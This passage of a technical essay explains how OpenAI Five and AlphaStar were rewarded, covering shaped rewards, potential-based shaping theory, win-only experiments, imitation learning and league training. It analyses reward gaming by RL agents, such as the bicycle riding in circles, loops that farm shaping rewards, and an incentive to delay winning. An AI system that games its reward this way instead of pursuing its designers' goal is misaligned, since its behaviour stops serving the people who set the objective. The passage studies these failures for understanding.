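rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, since a Dota 2 team wins or loses together. But rewarding a hero for a teammate's kill makes it harder to tell which of the hero's own actions helped, so they started at τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 during training. In the 2018 version, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97.

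In short comparison runs, completely selfish agents (τ = 0) improved fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, but agents with τ = 0.5 reached 150 and 175 sooner. So early in training, a reward further from the designers' goal produced better players.

The remaining adjustment makes the reward zero-sum. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average from each hero's reward, so the complete formula is

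rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄ − ρ̄(enemy)

where every ρ already includes the time factor. The order of sharing and subtracting makes no difference, because sharing leaves each team's average unchanged.

OpenAI said it used the subtraction to stop agents from finding situations where both teams gain. If all ten heroes collect 1,000 gold at the start of the game, each earns 6 and loses 6. If the heroes on one side average 1,200 gold and those on the other average 1,000, the richer side averages +1.2 per hero and the poorer side −1.2. The subtraction also gives agents a reason to defend towers without a separate reward for doing so, since every hero on the defending team loses 2.25 if a tier 1 tower falls at the start of the game. Tencent's program for a similar game adopted the idea, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

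### How large was the reward for winning?

The next table applies the time factor and team spirit to three events. It leaves out the enemy average and the separate reward for the ancient.

| Event | Minute 0, τ = 0 | Minute 0, τ = 1 | Minute 30, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hero gains 1,000 gold | 6 for that hero | 1.2 for each hero | 0.26 for each hero |
| The team destroys a barracks | 6 for each hero | 6 for each hero | 1.3 for each hero |
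| The team wins | 5 for each hero | 5 for each hero | 5 for each hero |

The minute-0 figures for a barracks and a win are only for comparison, since neither can happen that early. For a selfish hero at the start of the game, 1,000 gold is worth more than victory. For a hero with full team spirit at minute 30, victory is worth about nineteen times as much as a teammate's 1,000 gold and almost four times as much as a barracks. The time adjustment therefore shifts the balance towards winning during a game, and the team spirit adjustment does so during training.

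Discounting, however, shrinks the win reward early in the game. OpenAI Five's horizon, roughly how far ahead in game time it takes rewards into account, grew from 60 seconds to 840 seconds during training. Even with the longest horizon, a win 30 minutes away keeps only about 12% of its value. The 5 for winning is then worth about 0.6 at the start of the game, half the 1.2 from a thousand gold at full team spirit, so in the opening OpenAI Five was learning mostly from the extra rewards.

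*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a research platform based on a simpler strategy game, uses a similar reward: 10 for a win, 1 for each resource a unit harvests and 4 for each combat unit the agent produces. It points out that under such a reward, as under OpenAI Five's, an agent can earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning.

### Training on wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that was rewarded only for the result. They gave it a horizon of one hour, while the shaped-reward run in the same experiment used 180 seconds. The longer horizon matters because a win 45 minutes away keeps less than a millionth of its value under a 180-second horizon, but a little under half under a one-hour horizon. With the short horizon, an agent rewarded only for the result would have learned almost nothing about the opening.

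The win-only agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On OpenAI's scale, random play is rated 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins roughly 80% of games. A bot hand-coded by OpenAI's staff, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, is rated between 100 and 105. Ratings from repeated runs of the standard small-scale setup typically differed by about 2 points, so the agent's lead of at least 50 points over the bot is unlikely to be due to chance.

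This result surprised Berner and colleagues, but the win-only agent needed far more games than the shaped-reward agent to reach the same level. From watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this pattern because credit assignment is difficult, and a fight in the last few minutes is much more clearly connected to the result than a decision in the first few.

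The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. The gap between that and the 155 reached without the shaped reward does not measure the benefit of shaping, because the champion-beating version had vastly more training. It trained for 180 days spread over ten months, with network updates running on 480 to 1,536 GPUs. Small experiments normally used 64 GPUs and typically covered about a week of early training. The right comparison is with the shaped-reward run in the same experiment, which learned much faster. But the two runs also differed in horizon, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

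OpenAI had already tried something similar with its one-against-one program. When rewarded only for winning or losing, that program learned about ten times more slowly than with shaped rewards, and its progress stalled somewhat in the middle of training. It reached a rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, while the best version with shaped rewards reached 90. The two games have separate rating scales, so this 70 can't be compared with the 155 in the five-player game.

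The two experiments show why OpenAI did not rely on the win signal alone. If a tenfold slowdown also applied to the full game, ten months of training would become more than eight years. But the experiments don't show that the win signal is insufficient for top play in Dota 2, because neither agent got stuck at a beginner's level and both trained far less than the champion. The win signal may work better in other large games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in a strategy game from the win signal alone.

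### What OpenAI left to scripts

The reward did not have to teach OpenAI Five everything, because hand-written rules still made four kinds of decision when it beat the world champions:

- Each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order.
- Heroes bought items in a fixed order, and a simple rule kept them supplied with consumables such as healing items.
- A rule of thumb kept each hero's most valuable items in the slots where it could use them.
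- A separate program controlled the courier.

During training, OpenAI randomized the order of abilities and items so that the agent would cope with opponents who made other choices. It drew the extra items from those that people usually buy for each hero. According to Berner and colleagues, the system used no other data from human games.

The OpenAI team believes the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them once the agent was superhuman. Giving the agent control of a decision also carried risks. It might quickly learn never to use a new action, and so miss the few situations where that action helps. When the team first gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero at once, the network used it worse than the script had, and its overall play suffered. The team had to introduce the change gradually.

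The scripts complicate any claim about what the shaped reward achieved. Choosing items is a strategic decision whose benefits may take many minutes to appear, which makes credit assignment hard. OpenAI avoided that part of the problem by scripting sensible item choices.

When drafting heroes before a match, OpenAI Five optimised its estimated chance of winning and ignored gold and towers. Part of its network learned to estimate this chance, using the actual winner of each training game as the target. OpenAI computed the estimate for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups between two teams from its pool of 17 heroes. At each turn, the drafting program picked the hero that gave it the best estimated chance of winning, assuming that the opponents would also choose well.

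The most visible restriction on OpenAI Five's matches was the limit of 17 heroes, out of 117 in the full game. OpenAI also excluded an upgrade and three items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes (OpenAI, 2019). After several weeks, the system played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players, but it was not improving fast enough to be ready for the world champions. Berner and colleagues found that a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. But early training may reveal little about how hard it is to reach a professional level with so many heroes, and no version of OpenAI Five played professionals with close to the full set.

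### Results against human players

In August 2018, OpenAI Five played two games against top players at The International, Dota 2's main annual tournament, and lost both. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games of 38 and 21 minutes.

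OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times more training computation. Three days after the second loss, it also doubled the network's main memory component, which raised the total from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. The reward stayed much the same throughout the project, so OpenAI Five went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them without a reward more closely tied to winning.

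OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game, to check that the result was repeatable. Trained with about a fifth of the computation, this agent won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It reached this win rate before its planned increase in team spirit from 0.8 to 1.0, so each hero was still rewarded somewhat more for its own results than for a teammate's. At τ = 0.8, a hero that gains 1,000 gold at the start of the game receives a reward of 2.16, while each teammate receives 0.96.

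OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games from 18 to 21 April 2019 and lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. Human players abandoned many of the games it won, sometimes as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandons a game, although players probably left a few for technical or personal reasons.

These public games were meant to test whether people could exploit OpenAI Five, as they had exploited the one-on-one program. In 2017 players had beaten that program by luring dozens of creeps into chasing them around the map until its tower fell. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that this time nobody found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

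Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 games, almost a quarter of all the program's losses. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team relied on split-pushing, attacking buildings in several lanes at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. Ten wins with the same plan are more than luck, and they suggest a weakness that stronger players could have exploited with practice. The public games lasted four days, and OpenAI turned the program off on 22 April, the day after they ended. That was a short test, given that years of public use had not exposed KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack.

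## Why did the extra rewards not turn OpenAI Five away from winning?

A reward for something other than winning can teach an agent to stop trying to win. In 1999 researchers proved that one kind of extra reward never does this, but OpenAI Five's extra rewards were not of that kind. These rewards probably did little harm because they were given for things that help a Dota 2 team win, and because a team that collected them but neglected winning would lose to its opponent. OpenAI documented several parts of this explanation, but the whole is an inference.

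### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

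In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the same fault. Four positions lie in a row, with a goal after the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move from one position to the next toward the goal. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back between two neighbouring positions.

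From the far end of the row, going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Making ten round trips on the way raises the total to 116, and making a hundred raises it to 206. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going to the goal about 103, so the best policy is still to finish. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal only about 106, so the agent does better by never finishing. The same reward can therefore be harmless until the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. OpenAI Five gave them even more weight by the end of training, with γ at about 0.9998.

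### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In Klassen's example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a forward move then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip loses 2, the same as it would without the added rewards.

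The general proof adds up the extra rewards over n moves, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

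The condition on the final state matters in games because, if a game could end in states with different potentials, the agent would have a reason other than winning to prefer some endings over others.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to understand the result. Many learning programs keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. The paper proves that an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one given no extra reward but started with estimates based on the potential. The potential thus acts as a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess can slow learning, but experience eventually corrects it.

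A good potential comes close to the true value of each state. In one test problem that Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential rises by a fixed amount with each flag, because each leaves less of the task to do. Towers in Dota 2 are similar, since a team normally has to destroy some before it can reach the ancient.

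Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward not in the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment. That environment need not be the designer's, as Klassen's loop with γ = 0.99 shows. A designer who uses another form loses the guarantee that the best policy will stay the same, but may still get a good player.

### More than one agent

The original theorem covers a single agent. In a game, a player's best policy depends on what the other players do, so the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

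The theorem extends to games if we hold all the players but one fixed. The remaining player then faces a single-agent problem, and potential-based rewards leave its best responses unchanged. This is true of each player, so the equilibria stay the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) treat the general case, in which the players' gains need not cancel out. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) credit Devlin and Kudenko (2011) with showing that potential-based rewards preserve equilibria in games. If there are several equilibria, the result does not determine which one the players will learn, and extra rewards could well affect that.

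Abboud and Gal extend the idea to rewards that a program learns. Their method ranks whole sequences of play by the original sparse reward, trains a second reward function to reproduce that ranking, and trains the agents with the second function. They prove that two reward functions that rank every sequence in the same order give each player the same best responses to fixed opponents, and therefore the same equilibria. The proof assumes that the environment's responses involve no chance.

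They tested the method on agents finding paths across a grid, where it sped up learning as rewards became sparser and agents more numerous. But when the agents explored too little, they sometimes repeated the same moves, and the learned reward then reinforced the repetition. More exploration reduced the problem. The guarantee applies when the learned reward reproduces the ranking exactly, which it may not do while still in training.

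### OpenAI Five's rewards against the theorem

OpenAI Five's reward followed the potential-based form only loosely. Adding up the rewards as a hero leaves some condition and returns to it shows where the reward departs from the theorem. The amounts below are raw, before OpenAI's three adjustments.

| Cycle | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hero falls from full to half health, then heals | −0.56 | +0.56 | 0 |
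| A hero uses all its mana, then recovers it | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| A hero gains 1,000 gold, then spends it | +6 | 0 to +0.6 | +6 to +6.6 |

Health comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. In the version of the reward it published in 2018, OpenAI gave the agent the increase in its score from one step to the next, which is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the γ. This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

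The part in the first brackets is harmless potential-based shaping. The rest is a small, steady reward for being in a good state. With OpenAI Five's longest horizon, a hero receives about 0.14 a minute at full health and 0.10 at half health, which is a very weak incentive to be careful.

The time adjustment also keeps the penalty for losing health and the reward for regaining it from canceling exactly, because the same change in health counts for less later in the game. If a hero loses half its health and heals a minute later, discounting and the time adjustment together reduce the reward for healing from 0.56 to about 0.50. The hero ends up about 0.06 worse off, so it can't gain reward by getting hurt and healing.

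Unlike the reward for health, the reward for gold accumulates when a hero repeatedly earns and spends it. If the potential were the gold a hero is holding, spending 1,000 gold would reduce its reward by 6. OpenAI deducted nothing for spending, and added up to 0.6 if the hero spent the gold without using the courier. A hero that earns and spends 1,000 gold ten times therefore receives a total reward of between 60 and 66, while one that gets hurt and heals ten times receives roughly nothing.

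OpenAI Five's gold reward doesn't satisfy the theorem even if the potential is all the gold a hero has ever earned, which never falls. The hero could then keep its reward when it spent the gold, but it would have to give back the whole amount when the game ended, and OpenAI Five's heroes never did. They also kept their rewards for towers and barracks, so a team that destroyed every building before winning earned more reward than one that won by the shortest route.

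The reward also fails Abboud and Gal's condition, since it does not always rank a won game above a lost one. Suppose a team builds a lead of 2,000 gold per hero over the first 15 minutes, gives it up at a steady rate over the next 30, and loses the game at minute 45. The time factor makes early gold count for more than later gold, so the team finishes with about 5.5 more reward from gold than its opponent. Losing the game and the ancient takes away about 5.5. If we ignore discounting and the other reward entries, a slightly larger early lead would give the losers a higher total than the winners.

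### An incentive to delay

These faults could have mattered in a game that one team had nearly won. Suppose a team with full team spirit can win at minute 30 or keep the enemy trapped for five more minutes and then win. With OpenAI Five's longest horizon, waiting lowers the present value of the rewards for winning and destroying the ancient from about 6.1 to about 4.1. But the team keeps collecting rewards for gold and experience while it waits.

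When OpenAI Five delays a win, the extra reward makes up for the delay if each of its heroes gains on average about 310 more gold and 310 more experience per minute than each enemy hero. That is a wide gap, but a team that controls most of the map might manage it. Above that rate, OpenAI Five gets more reward by waiting, provided the win is safe. Each added percentage point of risk that the enemy recovers and wins lowers the team's expected reward by about 0.08.

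OpenAI Five doesn't seem to have played this way. Berner and colleagues write that it applied pressure effectively when it had a large advantage, and its second win against OG took only 21 minutes. It may have learned that delay is risky, or it may have learned to attack during early training, when its horizon was much shorter. With a horizon of 60 seconds, a win five minutes away keeps less than 1% of its value, so the agent has a stronger incentive to take a win within reach.

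### Why no exploit did visible damage

OpenAI's published accounts describe no version of OpenAI Five that learned to give up winning to collect rewards. Early agents came closest when they moved around in a group of five for quick rewards, a behavior OpenAI tried to prevent with its lane penalty. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the program's style of play.

The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, because developers can fix a bad reward without writing about it. OpenAI (2018) mentions "many bugs and unexpected behaviors" in its account of an August 2018 match. One of the oddities it describes had nothing to do with the reward. The program kept dropping wards, items that reveal part of the map, in whatever direction it was walking. OpenAI suspected the cause was a shared part of the network that controlled both where to walk and where to place wards,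 so it gave each decision its own copy.

The choice of rewards probably did much to keep the program playing to win. Berner and colleagues rewarded events that players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold, which buys items that make a hero better at fighting. A hero that pursues gold is therefore usually also preparing to win, whereas the bicycle got no closer to its goal by circling. The choice of events is documented, but its role in keeping the program focused on winning is an inference.

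In June 2018 OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five would give up gold from killing creeps in order to group up and attack towers, as professionals do, and took this as a sign that it was planning far ahead. But the program was also rewarded for destroying towers. A tier 1 tower gave each of the five heroes 2.25, the same reward as for gaining 375 gold. The program could therefore have made this choice just by comparing two of its extra rewards, without valuing winning above them.

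The zero-sum subtraction kept the two teams from both gaining reward through a truce, which was OpenAI's documented purpose for it. But it does not restore the theorem's guarantee, because a team can still gain reward by collecting more gold than the enemy instead of finishing the game.

The opponent limited how long a team could collect extra rewards without trying to win. The bicycle could circle forever because nothing interrupted it, and the agent in Van Roy's three-state example can also stay on the stepping stone forever. In Dota 2, a team that collects gold while the enemy destroys its base loses the game and can earn no further reward. The enemy also has an incentive to attack, because it earns reward for towers and for the gold and experience that come from kills.

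Self-play can correct a risky habit, as it did in OpenAI's one-against-one program. In August 2017 a new version began to lose a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, although it received reward for health. OpenAI considered going back to an earlier version, but then saw that the program played extremely well afterwards. It was sacrificing health for a later advantage by luring its opponents into attacking too aggressively. After more self-play, the program learned to counter the trick, which took that advantage away.

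Opponents may have removed reward exploits from OpenAI Five in the same way, but this is an inference. Self-play is a less reliable safeguard when both sides share a fault, as KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack showed. If both teams overvalued gold, neither might attack early enough to punish the other for it. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions, but all these versions had learned from much the same reward.

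The scripts that did OpenAI Five's shopping may also have prevented it from exploiting the reward. Dota 2 lets players sell items back to the shop. If the reward had counted the proceeds as gold gained, an agent that did its own shopping could have earned reward by buying and selling the same item repeatedly. OpenAI Five had little opportunity to discover this, though any such protection was probably accidental.

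OpenAI could also tell whether the reward had led the program away from winning. It could not use the reward to measure progress, because the reward always averages zero in self-play. Berner and colleagues instead had each new version play about 750 games against opponents from a pool of 83 reference agents. They calculated its TrueSkill rating from wins and losses alone, so a version that earned more gold without winning more often would not have received a higher rating.

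Exact evaluation helped make up for an inexact training reward. The designers used TrueSkill ratings to decide which changes to keep, although the ratings did not affect what any agent learned from a game. The use of TrueSkill is documented, but the suggestion that it would have exposed a harmful exploit is an inference. The ratings came from games against reference agents, most of which were earlier versions of OpenAI Five and might have shared its faults. Matches against professionals were a better check, because human players had not learned from OpenAI's reward.

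The choice of rewards and the presence of an opponent were probably the most important of these safeguards. They affected every training game, and they are the clearest differences between OpenAI Five and the bicycle example. The subtraction prevented one kind of failure, and the ratings could reveal a failure only after it had happened.

### The penalty for reaching level 25

OpenAI Five also beat amateur teams despite a mistake in its rewards. Its code had several bugs at the time, including a penalty for reaching level 25, which was then the highest level in the game and one that players want to reach. OpenAI commented that a program can beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

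OpenAI Five played well despite a seriously faulty reward. Jaime Sevilla, posting as Jsevillamol (2021) in *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, saw this as evidence against the common view in AI safety that goals are brittle, meaning that optimisation turns a small error in the objective into a large error in behaviour. Sevilla called the case "hardly conclusive" and suggested experiments to find out how far one can distort a reward before the behaviour breaks down.

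The one reply, from a user called Pattern, listed other features of the system that might explain the result. OpenAI Five was a team, and it had many shaped rewards to guide it towards sensible play in a very large game. Pattern also wondered whether the heroes' rewards were linked, for example by one hero losing reward when a teammate died. They were, through team spirit. At τ = 1, each of the five heroes loses 0.2 when one of them dies, instead of the dead hero alone losing 1.

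Pattern makes a good point about the number of rewards. A hero approaching level 25 would still have earned reward for gold, towers and winning, which encouraged it to keep playing normally. An error in one of about twenty reward entries is less dangerous than the same error in the only entry, at least if the other entries encourage the right behavior.

The bug may also have had few chances to do harm. Berner and colleagues list four games from 6 June 2018, all wins, which lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. Heroes seldom reach level 25 that early, so the penalty may never have applied in those games. It would have applied more often in long training games, but discounting gave it little weight in most earlier decisions. At the time, OpenAI was raising the program's half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half as much, from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at five minutes, a penalty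 30 minutes away counts for only 1/64 as much as an immediate one.

OpenAI compared the faulty code with a version that fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison can't show how much harm the penalty did by itself. The case is therefore good evidence that training can produce a strong player even when the reward has a large error in a rarely visited part of the game, but much weaker evidence about errors that affect every minute of play, such as the missing penalty for riding away in the bicycle example.

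During the project, OpenAI reduced one of these frequent rewards, the one for last hits, but the agent still received a positive reward for killing a creep. The kind of experiment Sevilla proposed would have to go further, for example by making the total reward for a last hit negative, and then measure how often the resulting agent wins.

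## If AlphaStar was rewarded for winning, why did it need human games and a league?

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This was closer to AlphaZero's reward than to OpenAI Five's, which had 21 entries. But when DeepMind trained a small-scale version without human games, the agent was weaker than the easiest computer opponent built into StarCraft II. Human games gave AlphaStar strategies that it would rarely have found by trial and error. DeepMind added the league, a population of opponents, because a strategy that beats one StarCraft II player may lose to another. The training objective also included some of the human data, so AlphaStar did not learn from winning alone.

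### Why the win signal was not enough to start from

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, rewarded AlphaStar only at the end of the match. They applied no discount, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games", so the win counted in full from the first second of a game that lasts about ten minutes. With the discount from OpenAI Five's longest horizon, the win would have counted for about half as much at the start.

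The agent has to work out which of several thousand actions led to the result. As in AlphaZero, a value function predicts the result partway through the game, but in StarCraft II much of the opponent's army is out of sight. During training, Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave the value function both players' observations, while the policy received only its own side's. In a test against fixed opponents, an agent trained this way won 82% of its games on average, compared with 22% for one whose value function received only its own side's observations. Both agents had the same reward, so the improvement came from a better estimate of who was ahead.

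Exploration was harder to fix. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often. To discover that air units are good, it would have to both build them and use them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps that random variation is very unlikely to produce.

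Suppose the agent wins 60% of games with ground units, 20% with badly handled air units and 75% with well-handled ones. The expected rewards are 0.2, −0.6 and 0.5. The reward function ranks the three correctly, but early attempts at air units average −0.6, so training makes the agent less likely to try them again and it may never learn to handle them well.

More games help only up to a point. In an online question-and-answer session about an early version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and Silver said its longest-trained agents had about 10 million games of experience. An agent with a one-in-five chance of picking each item correctly would complete a particular sequence of 20 buildings and units about once in 95 trillion games. This overstates the problem, because many sequences can win and agents don't choose entirely at random, but the win signal still gives no credit for getting the first ten items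 right. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the finished program, concludes that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a good league.

### What AlphaStar took from human games

Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, publishes recordings of games played on its online ladder. About 20 million are available, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later project on learning the game from recordings alone. AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 of these recordings, all from players in the top 22%.

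The network learned to predict each player's next action. At every step, training reduced the KL divergence between the human's action and the network's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and for a single recorded action it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that action. This loss is 2.3 if the network gave the action a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the probability was 90%.

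Vinyals and colleagues also summarised each recording in a statistic called z. It lists the player's build order, which is the first 20 buildings and units they made, and everything else that appeared during the game, such as later units and upgrades. The network received z as an extra input, so it could learn many strategies and play whichever one z described. The researchers left z blank in 10% of cases so that the network also learned to play without it.

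The researchers then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, around Grandmaster level. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" computer player from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. Because they chose only winning games, the imitation training also included a crude form of the win signal.

AlphaGo had also started from human games, but AlphaStar kept using them throughout reinforcement learning. Its training penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, again measured by KL divergence. This discouraged the agent from abandoning air units, so it kept trying them for longer.

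The main agents, which DeepMind meant to test against people, also received pseudo-rewards for following a strategy z drawn at random from the human games. One pseudo-reward used the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a Gateway, an Assimilator, a Cybernetics Core and a Stargate, and the agent built a Robotics Facility instead of the Stargate, the edit distance is 1.

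The other pseudo-reward covered the rest of z and used the Hamming distance, which is the number of places where two lists of the same length differ. If the human built Void Rays but no Immortals, and the agent built Immortals but no Void Rays, the lists differ in two places.

Each pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the two draws were independent, both were inactive about 56% of the time. The agent also had a separate value function for each, which kept its prediction of the match result separate from its prediction of how closely it would follow the human.

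### How much the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human data by adding them one at a time. The Elo ratings below use a scale where a player that never acts is rated 0, the built-in "very easy" player 418 and the built-in "elite" player 603.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
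| The same, with the penalty for departing from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies z to follow | 1,540 |

An agent trained only by imitation was rated 787 points higher than the agent with no human data. Reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380, even though it discouraged the agent from changing its play. This would make sense if an agent without the penalty quickly settled on a few strategies, because the opponents used for the ratings included agents that specialised in 17 different strategies, such as early air units.

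A test of AlphaStar's speed limit gives some support to this explanation. DeepMind capped the agent's actions per minute to keep the game comparable with human play. Without the cap, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392, although acting faster should have made winning easier. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent's training may have gone more into precise unit control than into varied strategies.

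The test of human data used a simplified setup in which agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, without exploiters, and trained for 10 billion steps. At the 50,000 steps per second that DeepMind reports, a main agent in the full 44-day run processed about 190 billion. The figure of 149 therefore shows that agents trained on the win signal alone made almost no progress in about a twentieth of the full training, but it doesn't rule out later improvement. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) correctly points out that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when it started from human demonstrations, but DeepMind published no full-length run without them.

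The imitation agents did surprisingly well against people, averaging a rating of 3,699 on Blizzard's online ladder, above 84% of ranked players. Irpan had not expected imitation to work in StarCraft II at all (*An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*). An imitator's small mistakes take it into positions that the humans seldom reached, where it makes larger mistakes. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the game's length, so a game ten times as long could have a hundred times the error. Irpan guessed that a large collection of games by players of varied skill contains enough mistakes and recoveries to teach the agent to recover from its own mistakes.

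Learning from human games made AlphaStar a strong player before it was rewarded for winning. It was not yet among the best, and its further progress depended on which opponents it played.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In rock-paper-scissors, no choice is best against every opponent. StarCraft II has similar cycles, because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. Suppose strategy A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Against a population that plays all three equally often, each strategy wins half its games. If 60% of the population plays A and the rest split evenly between B and C, then C wins 62% of its games, A 50% and B 38%. As more players switch to C, B becomes the best choice, and after that A.

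The best way to win depends on the opponents, as KataGo's losses to a very weak attacker showed in Go. In StarCraft II, this also affects ordinary training. An agent that plays only its latest self can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely, learning each one to beat another and forgetting how to beat those it no longer faces.

The usual remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against all its earlier versions with equal probability. In theory this leads to a Nash equilibrium, but in the simplified setup it reached only 1,143 Elo, while plain self-play reached 1,519. The agent wasted many games on old versions that it already beat almost every time.

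Plain self-play had a weakness that the Elo rating barely showed, because an average over many opponents can hide one that the agent can no longer beat. Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble. This win rate averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% for an even mix of plain self-play and games against selected past versions, but the mix's Elo rating was only 21 points higher.

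### Main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar's league had 12 agents in training at any one time, and it regularly stored frozen copies of them as further opponents. By the end it contained almost 900 players. The training agents had three different roles:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games in self-play and most of the rest against frozen players from the whole league.
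- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. If they won fewer than 20% of those games, they also practised on the main agents' earlier versions.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of a reset each time the league stored a copy of it. These resets were another use of human data, because each reset exploiter started from imitated human play instead of the previous exploiter's habits.

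Exploiters received the same reward as main agents, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though DeepMind explains them by saying that "playing to win is insufficient" and compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three kinds of agent differed only in which opponents they faced, when the league stored copies of them and how often they were reset to the imitation network. An exploiter could therefore win with a trick that worked on only one opponent.

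Main agents met the frozen players through a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's chance of beating a given opponent, the probability of playing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

The power p sets how strongly the method favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives the probabilities in the third column below.

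| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

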